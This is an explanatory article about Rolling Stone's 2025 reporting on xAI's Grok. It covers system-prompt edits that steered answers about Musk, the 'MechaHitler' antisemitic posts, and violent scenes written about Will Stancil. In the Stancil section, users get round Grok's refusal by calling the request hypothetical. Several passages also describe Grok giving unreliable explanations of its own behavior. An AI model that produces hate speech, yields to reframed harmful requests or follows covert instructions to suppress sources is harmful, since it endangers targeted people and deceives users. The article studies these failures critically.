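# Miles Klee's Rolling Stone reporting on Grok, xAI and Elon Musk

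## What is Grok, and what did Miles Klee write about it?

Miles Klee is a journalist who writes about internet culture. In 2025, as a culture writer at Rolling Stone, he published several stories about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI. They covered an episode in which Grok praised Hitler, a line of sexualised companion characters, and a period when Grok praised Musk extravagantly. The stories raise a question about owner control, meaning the power of an AI system's owner to decide what answers it gives, which sources it relies on and what uses it is sold for.

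The Story's author page, *Miles Klee*, lists his journalism, a novel, *Ivyland* (2012), and a story collection, *True/False* (2015). Klee worked at the online magazine MEL before Rolling Stone, and WIRED hired him as a senior writer on its culture desk in January 2026. *Wired hires Klee as senior writer* (Roush, 2026) includes the staff memo, which describes his beat as the "weird, unexpected, and inexplicable corners of the internet". Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* names him and Futurism's Maggie Harrison Dupré among the reporters who have documented the damage AI products do to people's lives. His Grok headlines fit his beat, since each describes something Grok posted or xAI launched, and none is about how the model works.

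### The chatbot and its owner

Musk founded xAI in March 2023. The next month he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and complained that the makers of ChatGPT were training it to be politically correct. xAI released Grok that November, naming it after a verb from Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land* that means to understand something deeply. Grok runs on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. xAI replaces the model every few months. It released Grok 3 in February 2025, Grok 4 on 9 July and Grok 4.1 on 17 November, so two new main versions came out between Klee's first Grok story and his last.

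Musk also owns X, the social network where most people first encountered Grok. He bought it in October 2022, when it was called Twitter, and renamed it. On 28 March 2025 xAI took over X in a share swap that valued the network at $33 billion and xAI at $80 billion. From then on, one Musk company ran the model, the account that publishes its answers and the network where they appear. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and has renamed it twice since, but it was still xAI in the year of Klee's stories.

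### How @grok answers in public

People can use Grok privately in an app or on a website, much as they use ChatGPT. On X, they can also write "@grok" in a post or reply, usually with a question, and the @grok account publishes an answer in the same thread. Someone who doubts a politician's claim might reply "@grok is this true?", and the answer then appears under the claim, where everyone who scrolls that far sees it without having asked. xAI's instructions for the @grok account can also differ from those for the app, so the same question may get different answers on the same day.

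The fullest account of what people do with @grok is *Grok in the Wild*, a University of Washington study by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues for ICWSM 2026, an academic conference on social media. They collected 41,735 interactions, about 500 a day, between 15 August and 17 November 2025. For each, they saved the user's request, Grok's reply and the earlier posts in the thread, then checked after 48 hours how many people had viewed the exchange.

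Usually, almost nobody saw Grok's replies. Half had 20 views or fewer, three quarters had no likes and 95% had no reposts. The posts at the top of the same threads had a median of 39,304 views. Part of the reason is that the typical request came nearly eight hours after the first post, when most of the audience had moved on. The people asking also tend to have few followers, with a median of 184.

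That limits the idea that Grok broadcasts to all of X, but the volume is still very large. Mei and colleagues counted 7.1 million posts summoning Grok in the last week of August alone. That week was unusual (the @grok account had just released an advertising video with 78 million views), and their hourly average over the three months works out to about 3.9 million a week. Grok answered about 62% of requests. The mean reply had 147 views, seven times the median, which is consistent with a small number of replies drawing most of the views. Multiplying that mean by the average of 13,088 replies an hour gives roughly 46 million views a day. This figure is crude, since it counts views rather than people and leaves out replies that had disappeared by the time the researchers checked. Still, a change to Grok's instructions affects many small conversations at once, and occasionally a large one.

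The researchers also studied what people want from Grok. They read about a thousand of the exchanges closely, defined ten roles that Grok plays on X, and had Google's language model, Gemini, sort the full set into those roles.

| Role | What the user does | Share of interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Asks for a fact or an explanation | 34.6% |
| Advocate | Asks Grok to back the user's side | 19.4% |
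| Adversary | Argues with Grok | 12.2% |
| Truth Arbiter | Asks for a ruling on a disputed claim | 11.2% |
| Creative Partner | Asks for stories, games or parodies | 7.4% |
| Platform Guardian | Praises Grok for correcting falsehoods, or asks it to reproach someone | 5.3% |
| Stooge | Attacks Grok as a mouthpiece | 5.0% |
| Platform Insider | Asks about X or its users | 3.0% |
| Research Subject | Asks Grok about itself | 1.4% |
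| Advisor | Asks for advice or an opinion | 0.6% |

Advocate, Adversary and Truth Arbiter together account for 42.8%, and all three involve a disputed claim. People bring disputed claims to private chatbots far less often. The figure is approximate because it is often hard to tell whether someone wants information or support for an argument, and the researchers disagreed over such cases. Gemini's labels agreed with the researchers' labels about as well as the researchers' agreed with one another, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

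Spitfire News argues that people treat Grok as an authority, and that this gives whoever runs it an opening to deceive them. The Oracle and Truth Arbiter numbers support the first claim, but many users also challenge Grok. Some said it served Musk, others that it was controlled by the left and the mainstream media, and a few seemed to test its deference by asking whether Musk's jokes were funny. Users whose profiles signalled patriotism and conservatism were among the most likely to argue with it.

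The study began five weeks after the Hitler posts and ended a few days before Klee's story about the praise of Musk. It therefore describes ordinary use between scandals and cannot show how Grok behaved during any of the episodes he covered.

### Four places where an owner can change an answer

Suppose the owner of a chatbot wants it to tell people that Pluto is a planet. Astronomers voted in 2006 to class Pluto as a dwarf planet, and a model trained on a wide range of text will normally give that classification. The owner could intervene in four places.

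He can start with the training data, the text the model first learns from. He could drop articles about the 2006 vote or add many astronomy books from the 1990s. This is slow, because a large training run takes weeks or months and users see no change until a new model is ready. xAI's main releases of February and July 2025 were about five months apart. It is also imprecise, because thousands of documents about other things mention the vote. Outsiders can see almost nothing of the training data. Mei and colleagues note that it included X's own data, and Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry in April 2025 into the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The public learned only through a lawsuit, when Musk testified a year later, that xAI had partly trained Grok on the output of OpenAI's models. Some of Grok's habits may therefore have come from a competitor's choices rather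 than Musk's.

In post-training, which follows the first pass over all that text, a company trains the model further to shape its manner, its values and what it refuses to do. Typically, people write example answers or pick the better of two, and the training makes similar answers more likely. If the raters always prefer "Pluto is a planet", the model will learn to say it, and perhaps also become more favorable toward other demoted planets. A round of this can take days or weeks. Users may notice a difference, but they can't see what the raters preferred or when the model changed. xAI tested Grok 4.1 on live traffic for the first two weeks of November 2025 before announcing it, so some people were talking to a new Grok without knowing it.

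Changing the system prompt is much quicker than retraining. The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the operator places before every conversation, and the model reads it as part of the text it has to continue. If the owner adds the line "Treat Pluto as a planet", the next answer can reflect it, and he can remove the line just as fast. In July 2025 xAI added a sentence to Grok's system prompt, removed it and restored it within two weeks. But a model may apply a blunt instruction too widely and bring up Pluto when someone asks about Neptune.

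Of the four, the system prompt is the easiest for outsiders to inspect if the company publishes it. xAI began posting Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in May 2025, so anyone can compare versions and date the changes. But publication is voluntary, and Mei and colleagues describe it as periodic. A posted prompt also doesn't prove that Grok received exactly that text in a given conversation.

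The last method is retrieval, the fetching of posts or web pages while the model is composing an answer. The owner can change what is retrieved without changing the model. He could rank pages by Pluto enthusiasts above those of the astronomers' union, or block the union's site. This takes effect as quickly as a change to the prompt. If Grok shows its links, readers can check them, but they can't see how the pages were ranked or which ones were left out.

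Retrieval can also change Grok's answers when its owner has done nothing. In April 2024, when Grok was writing news summaries from posts on X, users joked about a solar eclipse and Grok produced the headline "Sun's Odd Behavior: Experts Baffled". If enough people on X joked that Pluto was a planet again, @grok might well report it as news.

So a user who sees the Pluto answer on X cannot tell from the answer alone which of the four produced it, or whether anyone intended it. Developers can partly check by paying to use Grok's models directly, with their own system prompt and search switched off. If the answer still appears, training is the more likely cause; if it doesn't, the prompt or retrieval is more likely. This test isn't proof, because the company decides which version of the model each user gets.

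### Klee's Grok stories

Four Rolling Stone stories about Grok carry Klee's confirmed byline.

- **8 July 2025, "Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Goes Full Nazi, Calls Itself 'MechaHitler'".** Klee reported on the antisemitic replies that @grok was publishing that day.
- **July 2025, "Musk's Grok Chatbot Fantasized About Breaking Into X User's Home and Raping Him".** This story is about Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and policy researcher, and the violent sexual scenes that trolls on X got Grok to write about him.
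- **14 July 2025, "Grok Rolls Out Pornographic Anime Companion, Lands Department of Defense Contract".** Klee put two pieces of xAI news side by side, a flirtatious animated character for the Grok app and a deal with the US military.
- **21 November 2025, "Grok Claims Elon Musk Is More Athletic Than LeBron James".** He covered a run of answers in which Grok placed its owner above famous athletes and other celebrities.

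Other newsrooms covered the same events, and some drew on Rolling Stone. The fact-checking site PolitiFact credits the magazine with reporting that the Hitler posts in July followed a troll account's remarks about children who had died in the Texas floods. The contract in the third headline was worth up to $200 million. According to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025), the same Pentagon office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that day, so the Pentagon had not singled Grok out.

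Klee's first story appeared on a Tuesday. The Friday before, Musk had told X users that his company had "improved @Grok significantly" and that they should notice a difference. WBHM's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself ‘MechaHitler’* also reports this sequence. Musk had complained about Grok's politics long before that, starting in the first weeks after its release.

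## How did Musk and xAI try to change Grok's political answers?

Users who got access to Grok in December 2023 found that it gave progressive answers about social justice, climate change and transgender identity. David Rozado, a research scientist, gave it the Political Compass test, a questionnaire that places people on a left-right scale and a libertarian-authoritarian one. Grok scored as left-leaning and libertarian, slightly further from the center than ChatGPT. Musk, who had been promoting Grok as the alternative to "woke" chatbots, replied that xAI would take "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral".

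Nobody outside xAI can say what the promised action was, because the company published no system prompts at the time and outsiders could not see its post-training. The test was also a weak basis for changing Grok, since few users ask a chatbot to agree or disagree with a list of short political statements.

A correction in August 2024 was easier to follow because the error was clear and the fix was public. After Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race, Grok wrongly told users that the Democrats had missed the deadline to replace him on the ballot in nine states. Several secretaries of state, the officials who run elections in most states, complained to the company, which then had Grok send people with election questions to the government site vote.gov. The later changes mostly concerned answers that Musk disliked, including several about himself.

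### The instruction to ignore sources about Musk

In November 2024, X user Gary Koepnick asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on the platform. Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s AI turns on him* that Grok named Musk.

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025 and was soon editing its system prompt. Users had asked which one person in the United States it would execute if it could, and Grok had answered with Trump or Musk. xAI changed the prompt to stop that. Users then discovered another line in the prompt: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

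With that line in place, Grok could still search for reports about misinformation, but it was supposed to leave out any that accused these two men.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, said a single employee had added the line on their own initiative and code review had missed it. He also said Musk had not been involved at any point, and no evidence contradicts him. Even by Babuschkin's account, one employee could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner without a colleague noticing.

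xAI took the line out once users had pointed to it. By March, according to Al-Sibai, in *You Are Being Updated This Week*, Grok was again calling Musk a top spreader of misinformation. When a user warned that he might switch it off, Grok replied that this would start a debate about "AI freedom vs. corporate power".

### South Africa and the Holocaust

Around 10 May 2025, Musk objected to an exchange in which Grok had described news outlets as reliable and accepted claims from organisations founded by the financier George Soros. Futurism could not tell which of the two had annoyed him. He promised a new model, Grok 3.5, that would reason "from first principles". IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI or Responsible Chatbot?* reports that it would also be warier of what a source claims about itself. xAI never released Grok 3.5, and its next main version was Grok 4, in July.

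Musk grew up in South Africa and has often promoted the "white genocide" conspiracy theory, which holds that black South Africans are systematically killing white farmers. In April, Grok told users that no trustworthy source supported the theory. On 13 May, Musk shared a video of white crosses along a road. The person who originally posted it said each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok to check, it answered that the crosses belonged to a monument for farmers of any race who had been killed.

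The next day Grok began bringing up the subject unasked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast asking Grok for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, a Baltimore Orioles player. Grok supplied them, then discussed attacks on white farmers. When some users asked what was going on, Grok said its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real.

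xAI issued a statement on the night of 15 May. Someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to @grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the day before, it explained, and the new text told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and to have staff watch Grok's answers around the clock.

Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* points out that xAI did not call the culprit an employee, and Gizmodo suspects Musk. The change was made at 3:15 a.m. in California, but Musk was travelling to Qatar that day, where it was early afternoon. He therefore need not have been up all night to make the change, though that is no evidence that he did. Gizmodo concedes that it has no proof, and that staff might have made the change to spare their boss another public correction. Musk had a motive,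 and the change came a day after Grok contradicted him, but the person who made it remains unidentified.

On Thursday 15 May, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok said six million, attributing the figure to "mainstream sources", but added that it was sceptical "without primary evidence" because people can manipulate numbers for political ends. Kassam (2025) points out in *Musk's AI firm blames error for its Holocaust scepticism* that the primary evidence is extensive.

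Kassam credits Rolling Stone with the first report of this answer, as does Ha (2025) in *Grok says it’s ‘skeptical’ about Holocaust death toll, then blames ‘programming error’*. Neither names the magazine's writer, and the report is not among the four stories with Klee's confirmed byline, so current evidence supports crediting Rolling Stone but not Klee.

Grok produced several explanations of its own. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) reports that a reply on the Friday blamed the unauthorized change of 14 May but still told the user that there was "some debate" about exact numbers. Futurism collected one reply describing the original answer as "nuanced, not skeptical" and another blaming a rogue employee.

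These replies are poor evidence of what happened. Grok generates answers about itself as it does any others, from its training, its prompt and whatever it retrieves, and by Friday X was full of posts about xAI's statement that it could have drawn on. The link is plausible, since an instruction to doubt the standard account of one atrocity could also lead Grok to doubt the account of another. But xAI's statement concerned a single political topic, and Grok's timeline is awkward because it puts the correction no later than 15 May, the day Grok gave the answer.

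### The June quarrel over sources

In mid-June a user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok replied that the data suggested right-wing political violence had been "more frequent and deadly". Musk called this a "major fail", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and wrote that he was working on it. *Elon Musk says he wants to “fix” Grok* (Andrei, 2025) traces the dispute to a post on X.

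Grok's answer undercut an argument that Musk was making that same week. A gunman had just attacked two Democratic politicians in Minnesota and their spouses, killing some of them. The Daily Beast lists Musk among those on the right who had wrongly suggested that the suspect was a left-winger, when reporting indicated that he was an anti-abortion Trump supporter.

The second June dispute was about Phillip Buchanan, who posts on X as catturd2 and has millions of followers. Grok had associated his account with right-wing extremism, and Buchanan complained that it was lying. Grok answered that the disagreement might be over its sources, "like Media Matters or Rolling Stone", which had documented his misinformation. Media Matters is a liberal group that monitors conservative media. Grok added that its training could introduce unintended slants, and asked for examples of lies.

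Musk stepped in on a Friday night, telling Grok, "Your sourcing is terrible." He said "only a very dumb AI" would believe those two outlets and told it, "You are being updated this week." Buchanan was delighted that Musk had taken his side.

Nothing in the exchange establishes that Musk was attacking Klee's own work. Grok named Rolling Stone but no specific article. The Post Millennial's *Elon Musk vows to update Grok*, a conservative report that prints Grok's reply in full, doesn't identify one either, nor does Al-Sibai. Rolling Stone had reported on the account before. According to Daily Dot, the podcast QAnon Anonymous followed up on the magazine's reporting and identified Buchanan in early 2023.

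Still, the quarrel bears on how far to trust Klee's Grok stories. Musk had publicly told Grok not to believe Rolling Stone, and within weeks the magazine was publishing damaging stories about Grok. Conservatives also had older complaints about the magazine. The Post Millennial calls it partisan, and Mediaite's *Rolling Stone Reports That Neo-Nazi Marchers Declared They Were ‘All DeSantis Supporters’* gives an example. Rolling Stone had reported that marchers in Florida preferred the state's governor, Ron DeSantis, to Trump, but it left out that they had gone on to curse DeSantis, as video showed. Klee had also been attacked over his review of *Sound of Freedom*, a film about child trafficking that many on the right admired. In The Handbasket's *How Rolling Stone's Miles Klee became an enemy of the QAnon Army*, he dismissed his attackers as people "whipping themselves into a froth".

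A reader who distrusts the magazine for these reasons can still check most of what matters here:

- **The Holocaust answer.** Mediaite, the same site that caught the DeSantis omission, quotes it. A letter from members of Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), cites Grok's post directly.
- **The June exchange.** Futurism mocks Musk and The Post Millennial cheers him on, yet they agree on what he and Grok wrote.
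- **Who catturd2 is.** Daily Dot's *Twitter icon Catturd, a Trump favorite, revealed* rests on interviews in Buchanan's home town and his own emailed answers.
- **What the account does.** Media Matters is no neutral party, but its report on his hashtag campaigns reproduces dated posts. In one he shares a hashtag with the words "Let's trend it", and later that day he celebrates its success.

Whether all this amounts to "right-wing extremism" is a matter of judgment that an archive of posts can't settle. Musk could reasonably have objected that Grok presented the opinion of two hostile outlets as fact, but he instead told it not to believe those outlets at all.

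The Post Millennial took Musk's promise to mean that xAI would retrain the model, but the change that outsiders could see was to the prompt. By 8 July, a few days after Musk announced an improved Grok, Fortune (2025) was reporting a new instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased. When asked about electing more Democrats, Grok had said this would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The July instruction addressed Grok's trust in the press, which Musk had complained about in May and twice in June. xAI published the new wording under its own name and did not credit any individual.

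### What the New York Times measured

After the South Africa episode, the writer Max Read argued that such clumsy meddling could backfire on Musk, because people who see an owner steering a chatbot will distrust it as they would a newspaper. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes Read and predicted that later attempts would be subtler. The July prompt changes were subtler in that only a systematic comparison could reveal a general shift, though a user could notice an odd answer.

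Stuart Thompson and three colleagues at the New York Times published a test of Grok's political answers on 2 September 2025. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains that they took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research centre at the University of Chicago. They sent the questions to Grok through its API, the paid connection that developers use, and placed xAI's old system prompts before them to recreate earlier versions of Grok. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* notes that they asked the questions repeatedly, which matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. They collected thousands of answers, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

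Swapping the prompts is a better test than collecting old posts. If the same model runs with two versions of the prompt, a consistent difference in its answers must come from the prompt. The test was possible because the May scandal led xAI to publish its prompts. It cannot detect unpublished instructions or changes in training.

By 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. FlowingData (2025) also quotes the finding that about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Out of 41 answers, at least 21 therefore moved right, about 13 or 14 moved left and only a handful did not move. These figures don't show how far each answer moved.

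Grok's answers to the question about political violence shifted as xAI changed its prompts. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to choose between left and right without more data. In early July, when xAI told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, it blamed the left. xAI removed that line after Grok's posts about Hitler on 8 July. On 11 July, xAI added instructions to be more independent and not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and Grok's answers moved further right. On 15 July, xAI put the "politically incorrect" line back. Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok closer to neutral again.

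The reconstruction does not exactly match what X users saw. The May version declined to choose a side, but in June the real @grok account answered that right-wing violence was worse, which provoked Musk. The public account can draw on posts and web pages that a test through the API may not include, and Grok's answers also depend on how a question is worded. The Times results are therefore good evidence of which way a prompt shifts Grok's answers, but weaker evidence of what Grok told any particular user.

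One change matched Musk's wishes especially closely. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix that by morning. WBUR (2025) reports that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, which Musk often warns about. The order of events makes his influence hard to doubt, but it doesn't show who made the edit or how. A general instruction to distrust the media would not by itself explain the new answer. xAI may have made a more specific change, or Grok may have picked up the view from Musk's own posts, which Grok 4 sometimes searched before answering.

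The leftward shifts on abortion and discrimination are harder to attribute to Musk's wishes. The published instructions mostly covered whom Grok should distrust and how boldly it should speak, rather than what it should conclude. They tended to make its answers on taxes or regulation more conservative, but on social questions its training may have moved its answers to the left.

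## What happened when Grok called itself "MechaHitler"?

Klee's story came out on Tuesday 8 July 2025, the same day as the posts it described. *Musk's Chatbot Begins Calling Itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Newser's summary of the story, reports that four days after Musk claimed to have improved Grok, the chatbot was calling itself "MechaHitler" and "spewing hate speech about Jewish people". It had apparently absorbed antisemitic abuse aimed at an X account in the name of Cindy Steinberg. Newser links the posts to Musk by their timing and by Grok's claim that day that "Elon's tweaks dialed back the PC filters". It relies on The Verge for the changes to Grok's prompt and on the Guardian for the wording of the replies.

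Other newsrooms relied on Rolling Stone mainly for the "MechaHitler" name and the fact that Steinberg was a troll. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, credits the magazine with the fact about Steinberg. That fact was useful on the first day, when Gizmodo's *‘Round Them Up’* could not confirm who Steinberg was and Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update* was written as though Grok had correctly identified a real woman.

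### The weekend before

xAI had just changed Grok's published prompt. New lines told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* dates their publication to the evening of Sunday 6 July, and allows that xAI may have made other changes without publishing them. Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded the AI education nonprofit CivAI, thought the new text more aggressive than the old. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, adds that the previous version had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

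Grok was already giving antisemitic answers that weekend. In *No, Grok, No*, a blog post from the week of the scandal, Mowshowitz quotes an exchange that began with Grok listing biases that it said spoil Hollywood films. A user asked whether a particular group was behind them. Grok said yes, and replied that "Jewish executives" had founded the big studios and still dominated them, and that critics thought this influenced the content. The question was leading, and Mowshowitz concedes that someone determined to defend Grok could say it was only reporting what critics believe.

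Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) dates that answer to 5 July. The Forward's *Calling itself ‘MechaHitler,’ Elon Musk’s AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies* gives Sunday, 6 July, the day TechCrunch reported it in *‘Improved’ Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood’s ‘Jewish executives’*. If Axios is right, Grok gave the answer a day before xAI published the new lines, so either the lines were already in use or something else caused the answer.

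### From a screenshot to an antisemitic meme

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI changed some of the code that supplies @grok with its instructions. The change added back a set of instructions that the company had retired, though nobody outside xAI learned this until the weekend. It was 8 a.m. on Tuesday in Poland, and Polish users were among the first to notice a difference. *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity concerned with AI risk, contrasts Grok's neutral answers about Polish politics on Monday with its obscene ones on Tuesday. Newser, however, places Grok's insults to the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, "days" earlier, which would conflict with xAI's timeline.

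The Steinberg account had been posting about the floods in Texas that killed children at a Christian summer camp. The posts expressed gladness at the deaths and called white children "future fascists". Steinberg was not a real person. According to 80,000 Hours, whoever ran the account had stolen the profile picture and invented a Jewish-sounding surname to provoke outrage.

The reply that made the name famous came after an X user posted a screenshot of a TikTok video about women in the military on Tuesday morning. Someone tagged @grok underneath and asked, "Who is this lady?" The video had nothing to do with Texas. NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, found what looks like the same clip posted on TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods, and the woman in it appears to have no connection with the Steinberg account.

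Grok produced its answer by continuing a text made up of its instructions, the thread and any posts it had retrieved from X. Nothing in the screenshot pointed to Steinberg, so the name probably came from the retrieved posts. CBS News reports that users noticed Grok seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. The restored instructions required Grok to mention any news related to a post, which may be why a request for a name produced a paragraph about the floods. They also required it to reflect the post's tone, be engaging and leave out links, so readers had no source to check.

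In response to the user's neutral four-word question, Grok said the woman was Cindy Steinberg, a "radical leftist" celebrating the deaths of white children, and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." Gizmodo explains that neo-Nazis on X post this phrase after a Jewish surname to blame Jews for whatever has gone wrong. Grok most likely got the phrase, like the name, from other people's posts.

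Other users then asked what it meant, and Grok explained the slur and listed more Jewish surnames. When people pointed out that it had the wrong woman, it sometimes agreed, then went back to Steinberg later in the same conversation. According to a letter from members of Congress, published by the U.S. Senate, Grok repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour.

By then the far right had noticed, and Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, posted that "incredible things are happening". In the comments, a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with "this problem", and Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." When someone asked why that would be effective, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

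The name in Klee's headline also came from a user. MechaHitler is an enemy in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*, and 80,000 Hours traces Grok's use of it to a now-deleted thread. The account that introduced it had posted for years about wanting to bring back Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had coaxed into praising Hitler in 2016. According to Mowshowitz, Grok had a choice between this name and another antisemitic one, and he calls it "a bit of a stretch, but only a bit" to say that Grok proclaimed itself MechaHitler. Rolling Stone's "Calls Itself" is fair, since Grok kept using the name in other replies.

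xAI switched off @grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday. For a while the account answered with images alone, then it stopped doing that too. Staff deleted many of the posts, and that evening they took the "politically incorrect" line out of the published prompt. People could still use Grok privately, and by all the reports Mowshowitz had seen, it was behaving normally there.

### Will Stancil

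Klee's second story is also about 8 July, when users started asking Grok for violent sexual scenes about Stancil, who had run for the Minnesota legislature in 2024 and often argues with racists on X. Grok wrote the scenes. It also helped one user plan how to break into Stancil's house, according to *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025), published in a University of Minnesota law journal. Stancil had counted hundreds of such posts by the end of the day.

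The Rolling Stone headline describes Grok as "fantasizing" but omits the users who asked it to. 80,000 Hours found that Grok initially refused to join in a thread about assaulting Stancil, and that users got around this by calling the request hypothetical. Stancil posted that Grok would not have written such things for racist accounts two days before. If he was right, Grok kept refusing after Musk's announcement on 4 July and stopped only around the time of Monday night's change. The evidence is one remark he made during a quarrel, but it fits xAI's timing.

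He also asked Grok what had changed. It answered that "Elon's recent tweaks dialed back the woke filters", and it gave other users similar replies that day. These replies are no better as evidence than the explanations Grok gave in May, and The Forward warns that they may only be guesses at a plausible answer.

Stancil responded that it was "lawyer time" and invited lawyers who wanted to sue X to get in touch. He saved screenshots before the company deleted the worst posts. In the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025), he seemed much less troubled by the chatbot than by its users. "Who cares, [Grok is] a robot," he said, but the people asking how to get into his home were real. Less than four weeks earlier, on 14 June, a gunman had killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband at their home.

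A defamation case might have had some chance. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the Washington Post that broad limits on hateful but lawful AI speech would violate the US constitution, but that a judge might hold a developer responsible if its chatbot defamed someone.

### Several explanations in five days

xAI's first statement, on Tuesday evening, promised to block hate speech before Grok posted it and to update the model "where training could be improved". On Wednesday Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Later, according to PC Gamer, he blamed "a system prompt regression", meaning that the instructions had got worse after a change.

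Musk's remark about compliance fits the Stancil posts and the MechaHitler name, both of which users were trying to elicit, but not the reply about the screenshot, where the user hadn't asked for anything like that. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reports that Grok also brought up Steinberg unprompted in other posts.

The full explanation came late on Friday night in California, early on Saturday 12 July further east. xAI apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced" and switched @grok back on at about the same time, according to Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. It blamed Monday night's code change, which had been live for 16 hours, and said the fault was independent of the language model underneath. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes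 the technical part at length. xAI's engineers had run ablations, tests in which one removes parts of a system to find out which of them matter, and had singled out three of the restored instructions:

- to tell it like it is and not be afraid "to offend people who are politically correct";
- to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in the reply;
- to answer "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

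xAI argued that together these lines led Grok to put pleasing the user ahead of its values and to reinforce whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech. This explanation is better than Musk's because it gives a reason for the compliance and also covers posts by people who weren't asking Grok for anything. xAI said it had deleted the old instructions, replayed the threads that had triggered this behavior, and added monitoring and checks before release.

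xAI had told the public that the model was not the cause. But that same day, Musk wrote in a post quoted by Maginative that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the one produced by the first, large round of training. Both accounts can be true, since an instruction to match the tone of a thread does more damage if the model has learned a lot of neo-Nazi slang.

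### Does xAI's account hold up?

The Hollywood answer is the main problem for the code-change explanation. Even on the later dating, Grok gave that answer nearly a day before the code change, so the change can't have caused it. The Decoder reports that xAI called the affair an isolated incident, which is hard to maintain when an antisemitic answer had already been in the news on Sunday. Still, recommending Hitler is very different from repeating a conspiracy theory about studio executives, and Gizmodo, which had covered the weekend's antisemitism, thought Tuesday's was far worse. The code change may well explain that escalation, with the weekend's antisemitism caused by the 4 July update or something older.

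On Tuesday evening, xAI removed the instruction about "politically incorrect" claims, which is not among the three it later blamed. Its engineers probably hadn't yet found the code change and removed the line that seemed most obviously at fault. xAI did not give up such wording altogether. The Decoder points out that the prompt for Grok 4, released on 9 July, contained a similar permission. Outsiders can't rule out that the removed line contributed, because xAI published only the conclusions of its tests and did not report whether the restored instructions would have done the same harm without the weekend's additions. Two instructions that each push a model towards giving offence could do much more harm together.

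Reporters could not have known any of this on 8 July. They were reading the prompt that xAI had posted on GitHub, where the "politically incorrect" line was the obvious addition, and NPR and others traced the posts to it. The instructions that xAI eventually blamed were not in the public version. The company had offered the published prompt as a safeguard after the "unauthorized modification" in May, but outsiders who relied on it may have blamed the wrong line.

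None of this clears xAI of responsibility for the instructions. In the restored set, xAI told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", which is close to the wording Quiroz-Gutierrez describes from two months earlier. xAI wrote both the old and new instructions, and in both it told Grok to care less about giving offence.

Researchers disagreed about how much a line or two in a prompt can change a chatbot's behavior. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school that owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how a chatbot responds. Mowshowitz, writing before xAI's explanation, did not believe the "politically incorrect" line could have had that effect. He was very confident that adding it to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have produced nothing similar, and suspected that xAI had also retrained the model.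 He raised the possibility of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in others.

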